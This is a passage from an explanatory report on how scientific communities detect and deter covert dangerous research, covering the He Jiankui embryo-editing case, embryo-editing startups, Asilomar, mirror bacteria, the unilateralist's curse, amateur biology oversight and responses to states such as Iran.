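Members of He Jiankui's university laboratory worked on the study, including a postdoctoral researcher who helped explain the consent forms. A Beijing AIDS charity helped recruit couples in which the husband had HIV. The aim was to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that the virus uses to infect cells. Sperm washing already reliably prevented the father from passing on the virus, so the edit could only protect the children from infection later in life. One of the twins born from the experiment did not get that protection, because the edit had not changed both her copies of the gene.

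Whether the ethics approval was genuine is still disputed. The application carries seven signatures, including that of the committee's chair, a hospital administrator and former director of Direct Genomics. After the news broke, the hospital said that the committee had never met and that it suspected forgery. Zou, Li and Tao (2025) instead write in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* that the institution's ethics committee failed to follow the rules. The Chinese authorities have released no evidence to settle the matter. The study did not get a proper independent review, whether the approval was forged or came from a committee whose chair had a business link to He Jiankui.

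The experiment was exposed when Antonio Regalado of *MIT Technology Review* found its entry in an official Chinese registry of clinical trials. He Jiankui had described the study there without telling his publicist. The plan had been to announce the births a month or two after the summit, together with a scientific paper.

### The 60 people who knew or suspected

That publicist, Ryan Ferrell, later listed about 60 people outside the study who had known about the experiment or suspected it. The total is uncertain because it comes from one person who had worked for He Jiankui, and many of the scientist's colleagues and confidants did not answer Cohen's questions. But Cohen confirmed enough of the conversations to show that many outsiders had known or suspected.

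A few people helped or advised He Jiankui. Michael Deem, his former doctoral supervisor at Rice, attended the first consent meeting and later told the Associated Press that the volunteers understood the risks. Deem's lawyers have since said that Deem did not meet the parents of the edited children. Steve Lombardi, a business consultant, learned of the plans in August 2017, when He Jiankui asked for help finding investors for a "genetic medical tourism" company. Lombardi warned him to deal with the ethics but also approached several possible investors. Ferrell had misgivings too, but took on the publicity full time because a woman was already pregnant and the story would attract enormous attention whatever he did.

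Others objected in private. Matthew Porteus, a Stanford physician who had helped write the National Academies report, spent at least half an hour in January 2018 telling He Jiankui why the experiment was wrong. William Hurlbut, a Stanford bioethicist, repeatedly tried to slow him down. After learning of the pregnancy, Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate and scientific adviser to Direct Genomics, wrote that the experiment was "risking the health of the child you are editing" and asked not to be kept informed.

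Stephen Quake, He Jiankui's former supervisor at Stanford, says he first discouraged the experiment and, when that failed, urged He Jiankui to get the proper approvals. After the news of the pregnancy, Quake sent an email that began "Wow, that's quite an achievement!" Later, at the request of Ferrell and the laboratory, he tried to persuade He Jiankui to delay the announcement until a paper was published.

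Yu Jun, a prominent Chinese genome scientist, sat in on the same consent meeting as Deem. Yu told Cohen that he had not known of any plan to implant edited embryos. "If it's not my business, I pay very little attention," he said.

### Why they kept quiet

Kofler (2019), in *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?*, summarised the reasons scientists had given publicly for their silence. Some had been unsure of He Jiankui's intentions, or had thought that someone had talked him out of the experiment. Some felt obliged to keep a confidence. The most consistent explanation was that there was no global body to oversee such work.

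The doubts about his intentions are understandable, because he misled people. In July 2017, a month after the first consent meeting, he ended a conference talk with a warning to proceed slowly because one failure "may kill the entire field". Porteus left the Stanford conversation assuming that his arguments had worked. Jennifer Doudna, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, learned of the births by email only days before the public did, and at first thought the message was a joke. But doubt cannot explain why people who knew from April 2018 that a woman was pregnant stayed silent.

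Researchers normally discuss unpublished plans in confidence, and the participants in the California meeting had agreed not to reveal who attended. Fear of being wrong probably also kept people quiet, although few of those involved have admitted to it. Anyone who accused a young scientist of a reckless experiment on the basis of one conversation could have ruined an innocent person's career.

Business ties may have made some people more reluctant to speak up, though nobody has shown that money kept any of them quiet. Direct Genomics had licensed a technology that Quake invented, and several others in the circle advised the company or sought investors for it.

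Grimes's formula for conspiracies gives a group of 60 people only about a 2 percent chance of exposure in 17 months, even at the highest of the three leak rates. Aum Shinrikyo and the Reedley laboratory were much worse at keeping their activities secret, but the people around them included frightened members, cheated customers and neighbours with something to complain about. The people around He Jiankui had no such grievance because the experiment did not harm them, and they risked harm by reporting it.

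Hurlbut, who has offered the most sympathetic defence, thinks that many who had supported He Jiankui "ran for the exits" once the scandal broke, and that they should admit they had not known what to do in an unfamiliar situation. Those who objected can also say that they argued with He Jiankui directly, as colleagues usually do.

Kofler argues that anyone with enough knowledge and concern could have written a blog post or gone to a dean, the US National Institutes of Health or a scientific society. None of these had authority over a laboratory in Shenzhen, but publicity could put pressure on He Jiankui without it. Within two days of the first news report, he was answering hostile questions in front of the world's press. Kofler's criticism is most convincing for the months after April 2018, when those who knew could no longer treat the experiment as an idea that might come to nothing.

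Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of biomedicine and William's son, blames scientific leaders as well as the individuals. He argues that the leaders helped produce the experiment by leaving the decision to small expert committees, which failed to draw a clear line. Alta Charo, a bioethicist and lawyer, doubts that a firmer line would have made any difference to He Jiankui. Her doubt is reasonable, but a clear ban might have changed the behavior of the other 60 people who knew, because they would have recognized the experiment as a violation.

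### Condemnation and punishment

More than 100 Chinese scientists quickly signed a statement calling the research "crazy". The university said it had known nothing about the project and later dismissed him. Provincial investigators concluded that he had forged documents and evaded supervision in pursuit of "personal fame and gain", but they were not named and published no evidence.

In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Zou and colleagues explain that the charge was practising medicine without a licence, which was already a crime. China then amended its civil code and criminal law to ban implanting edited human embryos.

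Universities abroad revealed little. Stanford reviewed the conduct of Quake, Hurlbut and Porteus and cleared all three without releasing details. Rice was still investigating Deem when Cohen's article appeared.

All of this came after the twins were born, so it could only punish those responsible for the experiment. It also did not produce reliable information about the children. In January 2026 He Jiankui told The New York Times (2026) that the work had led to three "healthy, beautiful babies", but no independent doctor has publicly assessed them.

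### Could an earlier report have worked?

Chinese officials already had the legal means to stop the experiment. Research guidelines banned implanting genetically modified embryos, and *Canada's Assisted Human Reproduction Act* describes them as enforceable, with penalties for violations. Prosecutors did not need a new law either, since the court used the licensing offence. Japanese police had weaker legal means in early 1995, when making sarin was not yet a crime.

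There was also enough time to intervene. Quake, Lombardi and others knew of the plans in 2017, months before the successful pregnancy. Porteus had less time, since the twins' mother was pregnant by April 2018 at the latest. Even those who learned of the experiment only in April could probably have prevented the second pregnancy, which was still under way in late November and so almost certainly began after the first was announced.

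It is much less certain that an official would have acted. A foreign scientist would first have had to work out whom to tell, and Zou and colleagues criticise China's system for dividing responsibility among agencies with overlapping duties. Some local officials may also have known already. In a text message, He Jiankui mentioned discussing the date of the announcement with a "Mayor Xie". Two people close to He Jiankui identified the mayor as Xie Bingwen, a deputy mayor of a Shenzhen district, who did not respond to Cohen's questions. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, believes the Chinese government knew everything, but he infers this from its general surveillance powers and has no direct evidence.

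If officials were tolerating the work, a confidential report to them might have achieved nothing. Reporting it to Rice would have been safer, because Rice employed Deem and could have asked him what he was doing at a consent meeting in Shenzhen. Telling a journalist would probably have been best, because the Chinese authorities took no known action against the project until it was in the news, and then acted within days.

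### Is there anywhere to report such work now?

Schaefer, Labude and colleagues (2020), in *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed*, take a position between Kofler and the scientists she criticises. They argue that scientists' responsibility for research integrity includes revealing an experiment like this one. But they accept that those who knew had no obvious person to tell, because the experiment was in one country and many of them were in others. They propose an international channel for such reports.

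WHO took up the idea through a committee of 18 experts, which it had appointed in December 2018, within weeks of the scandal. In WHO's *Human Genome Editing* (2021), the committee made recommendations in nine areas, including illegal, unregistered, unethical or unsafe research. According to The Conversation's summary, the committee recommended that WHO create a mechanism for reporting such research, keep a registry of clinical trials that have ethics approval, and declare that human genome editing research belongs only in countries able to oversee it.

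WHO set up the registry after its director-general said in 2019 that it would be "irresponsible at this time for anyone to proceed" with clinical use of heritable editing. But *Human genome editing*, WHO's overview of its work on the subject, lists no reporting channel among the results. If a channel exists, a worried colleague would have trouble finding it, which would make it much less useful.

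A registry is a weaker safeguard than a reporting channel because it depends on the researcher. He Jiankui registered his trial and claimed ethics approval for it, but a reporter found the entry only after the twins were born. A reporting channel would rely on witnesses, and this case had about 60. They could pass on a suspicion without having to prove or publish it, though this would not remove their doubts or their fear of accusing someone wrongly. WHO could not raid a clinic, so it would still need a national regulator willing to act on the report.

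### The companies that edit embryos openly

Since 2025 several American start-ups have announced that they want to do lawfully what He Jiankui did in secret. In a 2020 survey of 96 countries, which Zou and colleagues cite, 70 had policies against heritable editing and none allowed it. In the United States, a clause in Congress's spending bills stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of edited embryos, but Congress must renew it every year.

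| Company | Became public | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap Bio | June 2025 | Stopped work in late 2025, out of money |
| Manhattan Genomics | August 2025 | Closed after about four months of operation |
| Preventive | October 2025 | Launched with $30 million for research |
| Origin Genomics | March 2026 | Testing its technology on cells in New York |

Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025) revealed Bootstrap Bio's work on embryo editing about 18 months after the company was founded, citing an investor and two people familiar with it. Manhattan Genomics, by contrast, chose to announce itself, and its co-founder Cathy Tie told NPR (2025) that she wanted to work "in the light, with transparency".

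That openness had limits. According to WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil*, the other co-founder, Eriona Hysolli, left partly because a separately governed company with the same name existed in the Cayman Islands. Tie says Hysolli knew about it from the start. Tie later founded Origin Genomics, which has promised to work only in the United States and under independent ethics oversight. Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, reports that the company is still testing its methods on cells. The Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against such work, says in *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* that Tie hopes to use state "Right to Try" laws to get around the federal ban.

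Preventive has the most money. Its backers include Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Sam Altman, head of OpenAI. Preventive says it will publish all its findings and will not run clinical trials until the technology is proven safe (Business Standard, 2025). But Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) cites reports that Preventive has considered experiments in the United Arab Emirates.

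Working abroad is the most likely way for a company to escape American oversight without hiding its work. At a conference in Berkeley in June 2025, the biotech entrepreneur Max Berry suggested implanting edited embryos in another country and said that, with good funding, "you could probably get this done" in 12 to 24 months. The organisers told the audience not to identify speakers or participants, much as at the California meeting in 2017. They later released some of the talks, including Berry's.

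The science has improved since 2018, but not enough to support Berry's timetable. In June 2026 a team at Columbia University reported using a more precise method, base editing, on human embryos. According to the New York Times, the team avoided the severe chromosome damage it had seen with CRISPR in 2020. But some embryos were still mosaics, in which only some of the cells carried the edit. A clinic can safely test only a few cells before implanting an embryo, so it could easily miss a mosaic.

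Scientific societies continue to oppose heritable editing. In May 2025, three gene and cell therapy organisations called for a ten-year global moratorium on it. *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, 2025) also lists supporting measures, including stronger laws, no academic or financial rewards for unsanctioned work, and restricted access to equipment and materials. That November, the same organisations responded to news of commercial projects by asking regulators, funders and journals to deny legitimacy to anyone working outside the established rules (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025). Smith and Hunt repeated the call for a moratorium the following August in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (2026).

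Two companies, Bootstrap Bio and Manhattan Genomics, have closed, but this is weak evidence that this pressure works. Manhattan Genomics closed because its founders fell out. Bootstrap Bio's chief executive, Chase Denecke, told WIRED that he could not interest enough investors. Scientists' disapproval may have put some of them off, but Preventive raised $30 million despite the same disapproval.

Losing grants and access to journals would also matter less to a start-up with private money than to a university laboratory. Restrictions on materials could be more effective, and one already exists. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts that licenses the newer editing methods, told Undark that its written licences forbid any use for heritable changes in humans. Companies need a licence, but non-profit institutions and government agencies can use the methods for internal research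 without one.

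## Does oversight by colleagues deter, or does it only react?

The gene therapy societies propose denying researchers money, publication and respect, which deters only people who want those things. Community oversight has its best record of deterrence with established scientists, who need their colleagues' help and have careers to lose. With most other people, colleagues and neighbours tend to react only after the work has begun.

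### When a threat deters

A person considering a covert project can weigh what they would gain by finishing it against what they would lose if someone caught them. Call the gain G, the penalty C and the chance of being caught p. The threat deters the person when the expected penalty is larger than the expected gain:

pC > (1 − p)G

This means p must exceed G / (G + C). If G is 10 and C is 30, p must exceed 10/40, or 25 percent. At 20 percent, the expected penalty is 6 and the expected gain is 8, so the person goes ahead.

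A hobby club or professional society can rarely impose as large a penalty as a court. If its worst penalty is expulsion, and the person counts that as a loss of only 2 on the same scale, p must exceed 83 percent to deter them. All these figures are the person's own estimates, so a penalty they have never heard of has no effect, however severe.

The condition also assumes that being caught takes away the gain, which is true if someone stops the project halfway. A person caught after finishing keeps the gain, so the expected penalty must exceed the whole of G. With the same numbers, p must be above 33 percent.

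Someone who wants publicity is harder still to deter, because they plan to reveal the finished work themselves, as He Jiankui did. Closer scrutiny by colleagues at that stage doesn't make discovery more likely. The person will go ahead if they expect the fame to outweigh the punishment. Colleagues can change the outcome only by stopping the work before it is finished, or by convincing the person beforehand that the reception will be hostile.

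### Certainty and severity of punishment

Under the formula, certainty of punishment deters slightly more than severity. If there is a 20 percent chance of a penalty of 30, doubling the penalty raises the expected loss to 12 and leaves the expected gain at 8. Doubling the chance of being caught also raises the expected loss to 12, but it cuts the expected gain to 6.

Nagin (2013), in *Deterrence*, reviewed studies of changes in police numbers and deployment, and found consistent evidence that police presence deters crime. But lengthening already long prison sentences had at most a modest deterrent effect. The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, adds that scientists have found no evidence that a harsher experience of prison makes people less likely to offend again.

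Researchers disagree about how much the speed of punishment matters for deterrence. A review published by the research company NSI (2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last. *Deterrence*, a chapter in a collection on criminal justice reform, argues that speed has an ambiguous effect even in theory, because people always benefit from delaying a fine, while someone facing prison may reasonably want to get it over with.

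The same chapter suggests that certainty matters more than severity partly because being caught brings informal penalties, such as other people's censure, that don't depend much on the length of the sentence. If so, friends and colleagues already impose part of the penalty for ordinary crime, and they can do so where no law applies.

These studies cover common crimes and a police force that offenders can see. Police do not patrol hidden laboratories, and the owner of one has little idea how likely discovery is. The research is a good reason to put effort into early detection of covert work before lengthening prison sentences, but we cannot use it to estimate how many biologists or programmers this would deter.

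### Four ways a community can prevent harm

Shared norms deter scientists before they weigh the risk of being caught, because a scientist who has learned to regard an experiment as wrong gains less from doing it or never considers it. Colleagues can also withhold the money, materials, advice or publication that a project needs. Early reporting raises the chance that a project is caught while harm can still be prevented. Loss of standing adds to the penalty, but only for someone who has a reputation in the community and wants to keep it.

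| Actor | Shared norms | Withheld help | Early reporting | Loss of standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career scientist | Strong | Strong, through funders, colleagues and journals | Possible, since colleagues see the work | Strong |
| Hobbyist in a shared laboratory | Moderate | Moderate, since kits are on open sale | Possible, since members see each other's work | Weak, mostly exclusion from the group |
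| Outsider with no standing | Weak | Only through suppliers and contractors | Only by family, staff or neighbours | None |
| State scientist | Weak if managers call the work defensive | Weak, since the state provides what is needed | Dangerous without a safe channel | Weak, since the state protects the career |

These are rough judgements from individual cases, and nobody has measured them. The greatest contrast is between Soviet weapons scientists and their Western colleagues. The two groups had similar training and reputations, but the Soviet scientists had no one they could safely tell about their work.

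Loss of standing among colleagues also cannot deter a scientist who is confident that no one will connect them with the act, even if they have a long career to lose.

### The Asilomar moratorium

The best-known case of scientists restraining themselves is the moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop this research until they could discuss its safety together. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, recount that the moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where participants broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

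Scientists had little incentive to break the pause. It lasted about eight months, so a scientist who broke it would have gained only a short lead. To get credit for that lead, they would have had to publish, which would have revealed the breach to everyone whose opinion mattered. In terms of the formula, the gain was small, detection was almost certain, and the penalty was damage to a reputation the scientist needed.

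That reasoning fails for a person who wants a weapon or a secret product and does not plan to publish. The moratorium also held only in the sense that nobody is known to have broken it. Asilomar is good evidence that competing scientists can agree to wait, but weak evidence about anyone outside their profession.

Journals later tried a more limited form of restraint. After publication of two studies in the early 2000s that some people thought could help weapons makers, a group of journals agreed to screen papers for information that was especially easy to misuse, though no law required it. Refusing publication takes away much of a career scientist's reward, but the experiment is already over by the time a paper reaches an editor.

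### The call not to build mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Living things almost always use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms. The immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise it, as might the viruses and other microbes that limit natural bacteria, and it could then spread unchecked.

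In December 2024, 38 scientists warned about the dangers of mirror bacteria and called for safeguards. Creating such bacteria had been a long-term goal for several of them, according to the J. Craig Venter Institute, an American genetics research centre. This is unusually direct evidence that a norm can prevent a project, because the people who gave it up are known and have explained why.

Funders have changed course too. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a team that aimed to design and build mirror cells, and Chinese and European public funders supported related work. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that such projects have since been scaled back or abandoned, and that several American funders have confirmed they will not pay for attempts to create mirror life. Some of the projects may have ended for other reasons, such as technical difficulty.

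Refusing to fund this work should be effective because it is expensive. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, knew of no researchers pursuing mirror bacteria, and cite estimates that making them may take more than ten years. A concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion, perhaps with help from AI, might be faster. Few private groups could raise that much without a funder noticing what it was for, though a state could.

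Scientists also have little to lose by agreeing not to make mirror bacteria. The clearest use for the bacteria would be to manufacture mirror molecules for medicines, and chemists can already make such molecules without them. Restraint would be harder if the bacteria promised a profitable drug or a military advantage, and someone who wanted a weapon would see the danger as a benefit.

The agreement is weaker on work that leads up to a mirror cell. *WHO's Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) notes that some scientists regard making a mirror ribosome, the mirror version of a cell's protein-building machinery, as a red line. Others want to use mirror ribosomes for manufacturing. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Ireland that he would accept mirror ribosomes only if nobody ever put them into a living organism or synthetic cell.

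A UNESCO bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror life, but by February 2026 no major scientific body had imposed one. Fady was disappointed because he thought a ban on research aimed directly at creating mirror life should be uncontroversial. Britain's main public research funder had only added mirror biology to a list of topics with potential for misuse.

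The danger is not fully settled. A German government advisory committee on biological safety supported the warning's main findings in 2025, and computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria. The evidence that they could evade immune defences is less certain, and Fady wants laboratories to test it with experiments that would not help anyone build a mirror organism. A norm that rests on this untested claim could weaken, and should, if the tests contradict it.

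*A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) still puts the possible creation of mirror life ten to 30 years away. But the UN's scientific advisory board warned in March 2026 that progress could reduce the cost and complexity of the work and increase "the range of actors who might attempt" it (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). Some of the scientists behind the original warning about mirror life wrote in Think Global Health that self-restraint was not enough and that governments needed to turn it into lasting policy. Sana Zakaria of the research institute RAND Europe found that many experts at first thought self-regulation might be enough, but doubted it after she took them through plausible scenarios.

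### The unilateralist's curse

Even if nearly every scientist behaves responsibly, a single one who disagrees can cause harm. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several people could each take an action that affects everyone, and each relies on their own judgement of whether it would do good. The most optimistic person then decides for the whole group, so harm can result even if nobody is selfish or malicious.

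In their model, an action has a true value V, which is negative if the action would do harm. Each of N people estimates V with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Call the chance that one person wrongly goes ahead *e*. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one person does so is

1 − (1 − *e*)^N

If V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, each person has about a 16 percent chance of misjudging the action as beneficial. The table compares a group of such people with a community whose norms have reduced that chance to 1 percent.

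| People able to act | Chance that someone acts, if each has a 16% chance of error | Chance that someone acts, if each has a 1% chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 1% |
| 4 | 50% | 4% |
| 10 | 82% | 10% |
| 20 | 97% | 18% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 63% |

Strong norms help a great deal while few people are able to develop a dangerous technology. But if 100 people can, and each is 99 percent likely to refrain, at least one will probably go ahead. This is why the UN board's warning about a widening range of actors matters so much for mirror bacteria.

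Real scientists read the same papers and argue with each other, which can correct one person's mistake or lead everyone to share it. Their judgments are therefore not independent, although the model assumes they are. Knowing that others object also doesn't always stop a scientist. He Jiankui heard several confidants object and went ahead anyway.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. These people could pool their information, hold a vote or defer to an existing institution. The paper gives the Asilomar moratorium as one example of a group deciding together. A person who cannot consult the others can still require a larger estimated benefit before acting. In a version of the model where the true value and the errors in people's estimates both have a standard deviation of 1, the best rule with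 two people is to act only if one's own estimate exceeds 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1.

One objection is that progress has often come from people who ignored their colleagues. Bostrom et al. give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought it wrong to do so. They reply that we may remember such people's successes better than their failures, and that other pressures may have held independent people back too much in the past. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online forum essay, argues that acting alone in this way is mostly beneficial. That argument is more convincing for a published idea, which others can criticise, than for an organism that nobody could recall after its release.

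Ellsberg's case also shows a difficulty with community oversight. A person who reports a colleague often acts alone and against the group's wishes, so a norm of deferring to colleagues could restrain a reckless experimenter but also silence the only witness willing to speak. A community that adopts this norm needs to make an exception for reporting.

### Hobby biologists and the FBI

Amateurs who do biology in home or shared laboratories have tried to set their own norms. Their online network, DIYbio, began in 2009. According to DIYbio, people from five European countries met in London in May 2011 to write a code of ethics, and members of North American groups met in San Francisco that July to write another. The North American code has seven short principles. One is that people should use biotechnology only for peaceful purposes, and the entire entry on safety is "Adopt safe practices". DIYbio's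 *Code of Ethics* notes that neither group has formally revised its code since.

Shared laboratories have more practical rules. *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation* (Mehlman, Conlon and Pearlman, 2023) found that most allow only work at the lowest biosafety level, which poses no significant risk to people or the environment, though at least one in California allows the next level up. The laboratories usually require a safety committee to review a proposed experiment first. This review is probably the community's most useful safeguard, because the committee can withhold help before the work starts.

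The rules are weakest for someone working alone. In 2013 DIYbio launched a service through which volunteer experts answered amateurs' safety questions, but it closed because liability insurance cost too much. DIYbio had largely stopped operating by 2018. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the online platform Just One Giant Lab set up a biosafety board and guidelines. *Navigating biosafety concerns within COVID-19 do-it-yourself (DIY) science*, an observation and interview study, found that most participants took safety seriously, but that the platform built on a decade of efforts that had depended largely on outside funding.

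A community laboratory's main penalty is to exclude a member, and Mehlman and colleagues doubt that this would deter a determined rogue. They note that similar hobbies, including amateur rocketry, drones and ham radio, don't rely entirely on self-regulation. Even so, they judge the arrangements adequate for now, because they know of no dangerous lapses in community laboratories and most home laboratories aren't sophisticated enough to work with dangerous infectious agents.

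The FBI has changed its approach to these groups. In 2004 and 2008 its agents raided basement laboratories that they suspected of holding dangerous chemicals. From 2009 it sent observers to amateurs' meetings, and it later helped organise conferences and safety training. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, an interview from the late 2010s, the FBI agent Edward You described a network with at least one specially trained coordinator in each of the bureau's 56 field offices. The coordinators get to know local universities, companies and hobby laboratories, so that members have a specific person to call. He compared the result to a "neighborhood watch".

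When asked whether any leads had come from the hobby laboratories, Edward You of the FBI said there had been "no identified threats". The amateurs had instead told the FBI where the technology was heading. The absence of identified threats could mean that the outreach deterred people, that no member had ever planned anything dangerous, or that the FBI missed someone. This network would not have included the Reedley laboratory anyway, because its owner ran a business and was not part of a hobby group.

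### Does surveillance drive amateurs away?

Closer surveillance could weaken community oversight. An amateur who expects a raid may stop attending meetings, asking for advice or describing experiments online, so the people best able to spot a dangerous project would no longer see it. Mehlman and colleagues consider this the most important reason to keep relying on self-governance.

Amateur biologists have had some reason to fear law enforcement. *The Worry of Biohacking* (Zimmer, 2009) describes the artist Steven Kurtz's "Kafkaesque experience with the FBI" over a DNA-copying machine and some harmless soil bacteria he had at home. A year later, DIYbio's co-founder, Jason Bobe, joked that its mailing list was 30 percent spammers and 70 percent law enforcement.

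Differences between countries fit the argument. *Make your own laboratory*, an interview study from 2025, found that Canadian hobby biologists talked casually about their home laboratories, while some in Germany and Britain avoided the subject. Canada has relatively permissive rules, and its public health agency has hosted summits for amateurs. According to Mehlman and colleagues, German law forbids gene editing outside licensed laboratories. But the interview study also links Canadian openness to admiration for people who start companies in garages, so the law may not be the main cause. We can also learn little from interviews about people who refuse to talk to anyone.

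Strict rules may also reduce the number of people who try risky work. If a ban halves the number of home experimenters but makes the rest secretive, its net effect depends on who stops. Careful people are the most likely to obey, which would leave a smaller group that is harder to detect and more reckless on average. The FBI's coordinators are a reasonable compromise, provided that amateurs believe the FBI will talk to them rather than raid them if they call about an odd request.

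### Why people hesitate to report

Someone who suspects a colleague faces a calculation much like the one facing the person they suspect. Let *s* be the chance that the suspicion is right, B the value to the reporter of making a correct report, and L the cost to them of making a false one. Reporting is worthwhile when

*s*B > (1 − *s*)L

If B is 20 and L is 5, the reporter needs to be at least 20 percent sure. But suspicion is weakest early on, when a report could prevent the most. By the time the evidence is strong enough, the work is often well advanced, so community oversight tends to be reactive even when people behave sensibly.

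This problem is worse for people close to the suspect. Family and friends often know what a lone terrorist intends, but even a correct report is painful for a relative because it may send someone they love to prison. If that reduces B to 5, the relative must be at least 50 percent sure before reporting. The people who know most about a covert project usually have the most to lose by reporting it. Outsiders such as Aum Shinrikyo's neighbours have less to lose, but they rarely understand what they have noticed.

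Reducing the harm done by a mistaken report should therefore lead people to report earlier. If L falls from 5 to 1 while B stays at 20, the threshold drops from 20 percent to about 5 percent. You's outreach aimed at something like this. He wanted scientists to feel able to call a coordinator they had met and say "it may not mean much but this doesn't look right". A confidential conversation also does less harm to the suspected person if the caller is wrong.

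Hobby biologists have no clear duty to report a rogue experiment to the authorities. Their community's biosafety handbook gives no guidance on whether they should, and Mehlman and colleagues think that someone who merely stayed silent would be unlikely to be successfully prosecuted or sued. They suggest an ethical obligation to report. This would give a reluctant witness an excuse for speaking up, though it might also discourage people from asking questions whose answers they would have to report.

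### Measuring what did not happen

Projects abandoned out of fear or conscience usually leave no record. Suppose the FBI meets 1,000 hobby biologists, ten of them have been considering something dangerous, and all ten drop the idea. The bureau's files would contain no threats, just as they would if nobody had considered anything dangerous, or if two people had gone ahead without being noticed. A count of known cases therefore cannot show whether the programme fully succeeded, was unnecessary or failed.

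Criminologists partly avoid this problem by comparing crime before and after a change in policing, or between places with different policing. Attempts to build weapons are too rare for such comparisons, even across 56 field offices. Researchers could instead study lesser breaches that happen more often, such as experiments that members of a shared laboratory start without approval. If breaches fell in laboratories where a safety committee began regular checks, but not in similar laboratories without them, that would be evidence of deterrence, though it might not apply to people with a violent aim.

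Abandoned plans are another source of evidence. The scientists who gave up mirror bacteria could say when they changed their minds and whether the danger, their colleagues or the loss of funding persuaded them. Funders hold withdrawn and rejected applications that would show whether people moved to a different topic or funder. Interviewers could also ask former extremists why they dropped a plot, although people often give flattering reasons for their decisions.

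Experiments could measure parts of the process directly. Researchers could give scientists the same invented scenario, with the chance of being caught randomly set at 10 or 50 percent, and ask whether a colleague in that position would go ahead. With official permission, they could also send laboratories a harmless but suspicious request and count how many refuse, ask questions or tell someone. The first experiment would record only opinions. The second would show how often laboratories refuse to help or report the request, but not whether potential offenders know or care about this.

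The simplest improvement would be to record how far the work had gone when each report arrived. If most reports concern plans, the community is helping to prevent harm, and if most concern finished experiments, it is reacting. The FBI could publish these figures without naming anyone. In cases of a potential crime, You described "very rapid reporting", but gave no number of reports and did not say how far the work had gone.

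## What happens after a state or a small group is found out?

A suspected small actor has to deal with the police and courts of the country it is in, while a suspected state faces other governments, which have no authority over it and can only persuade, pay, punish or attack it. Police can enter a building with a judge's permission, but international inspectors generally need the permission of the government they suspect.

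### Who decides, and on what proof

The standards of proof for small actors in this table are American, and most democracies use similar ones.

| Target | Response | Who decides | Proof needed | Timing in one case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Private diplomacy | Leaders and diplomats | No set standard | Soviet bioweapons: eight months from the Western complaint in 1990 to the first visit |
| State | Inspection | An agency, with the suspect's consent | Unanswered questions about a declaration | Syrian reactor: about four years from the bombing to a conclusion |
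| State | UN sanctions | Security Council, where five countries have a veto | No set standard | Iran: just over four years from exposure |
| State | Sabotage or force | Leaders of other states | No set standard, and no court checks it first | Iran: one day after a formal finding against it in 2025 |
| Small actor | Search | A judge | Probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds | Reedley: three months from the first visit to the warrant |
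| Small actor | Arrest | Police, usually with a judge | Probable cause | Cologne: weeks after the order for castor beans |
| Small actor | Prosecution | Prosecutors, then a judge or jury | Beyond reasonable doubt | Reedley: 31 months from arrest to verdict |
| Small actor | Closure | Officials or a court | Breach of a licence, code or law | Aum Shinrikyo: seven months from the subway attack to a dissolution order |

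A police case against a small group usually moves from a search to an arrest to a trial, and the proof required rises as the consequences for the suspect become more serious. Governments confronting another state don't have to follow a set order. They can impose sanctions before an inspection or bomb a site during negotiations, and they decide for themselves how much evidence is enough.

Private diplomacy lets a government back down without public humiliation and protects the spies or defectors who exposed it. It also gives the suspected government time to prepare. After Britain and the United States complained privately to Soviet leaders in May 1990, Soviet staff had eight months to rehearse their cover stories before the first visit.

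### Iran's exposure and the 2015 agreement

Iran started a centrifuge programme in 1985, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Milestones*. Centrifuges enrich uranium by raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, and weapons use about 90 percent.

Iran's nuclear work stayed hidden for 17 years, until an Iranian exile group told a press conference about undeclared facilities in August 2002. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), a report for the US Congress, notes that only some of the group's information proved accurate. The Associated Press' *US–Iran nuclear timeline* partly credits Western intelligence services with revealing the enrichment plant at Natanz.

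Britain, France and Germany began talks with Iran in June 2003, and Iran suspended enrichment that October. American intelligence agencies later concluded that it had also halted a nuclear weapons programme late that year. Diplomacy may not have been the only cause, because American troops had invaded neighbouring Iraq in March.

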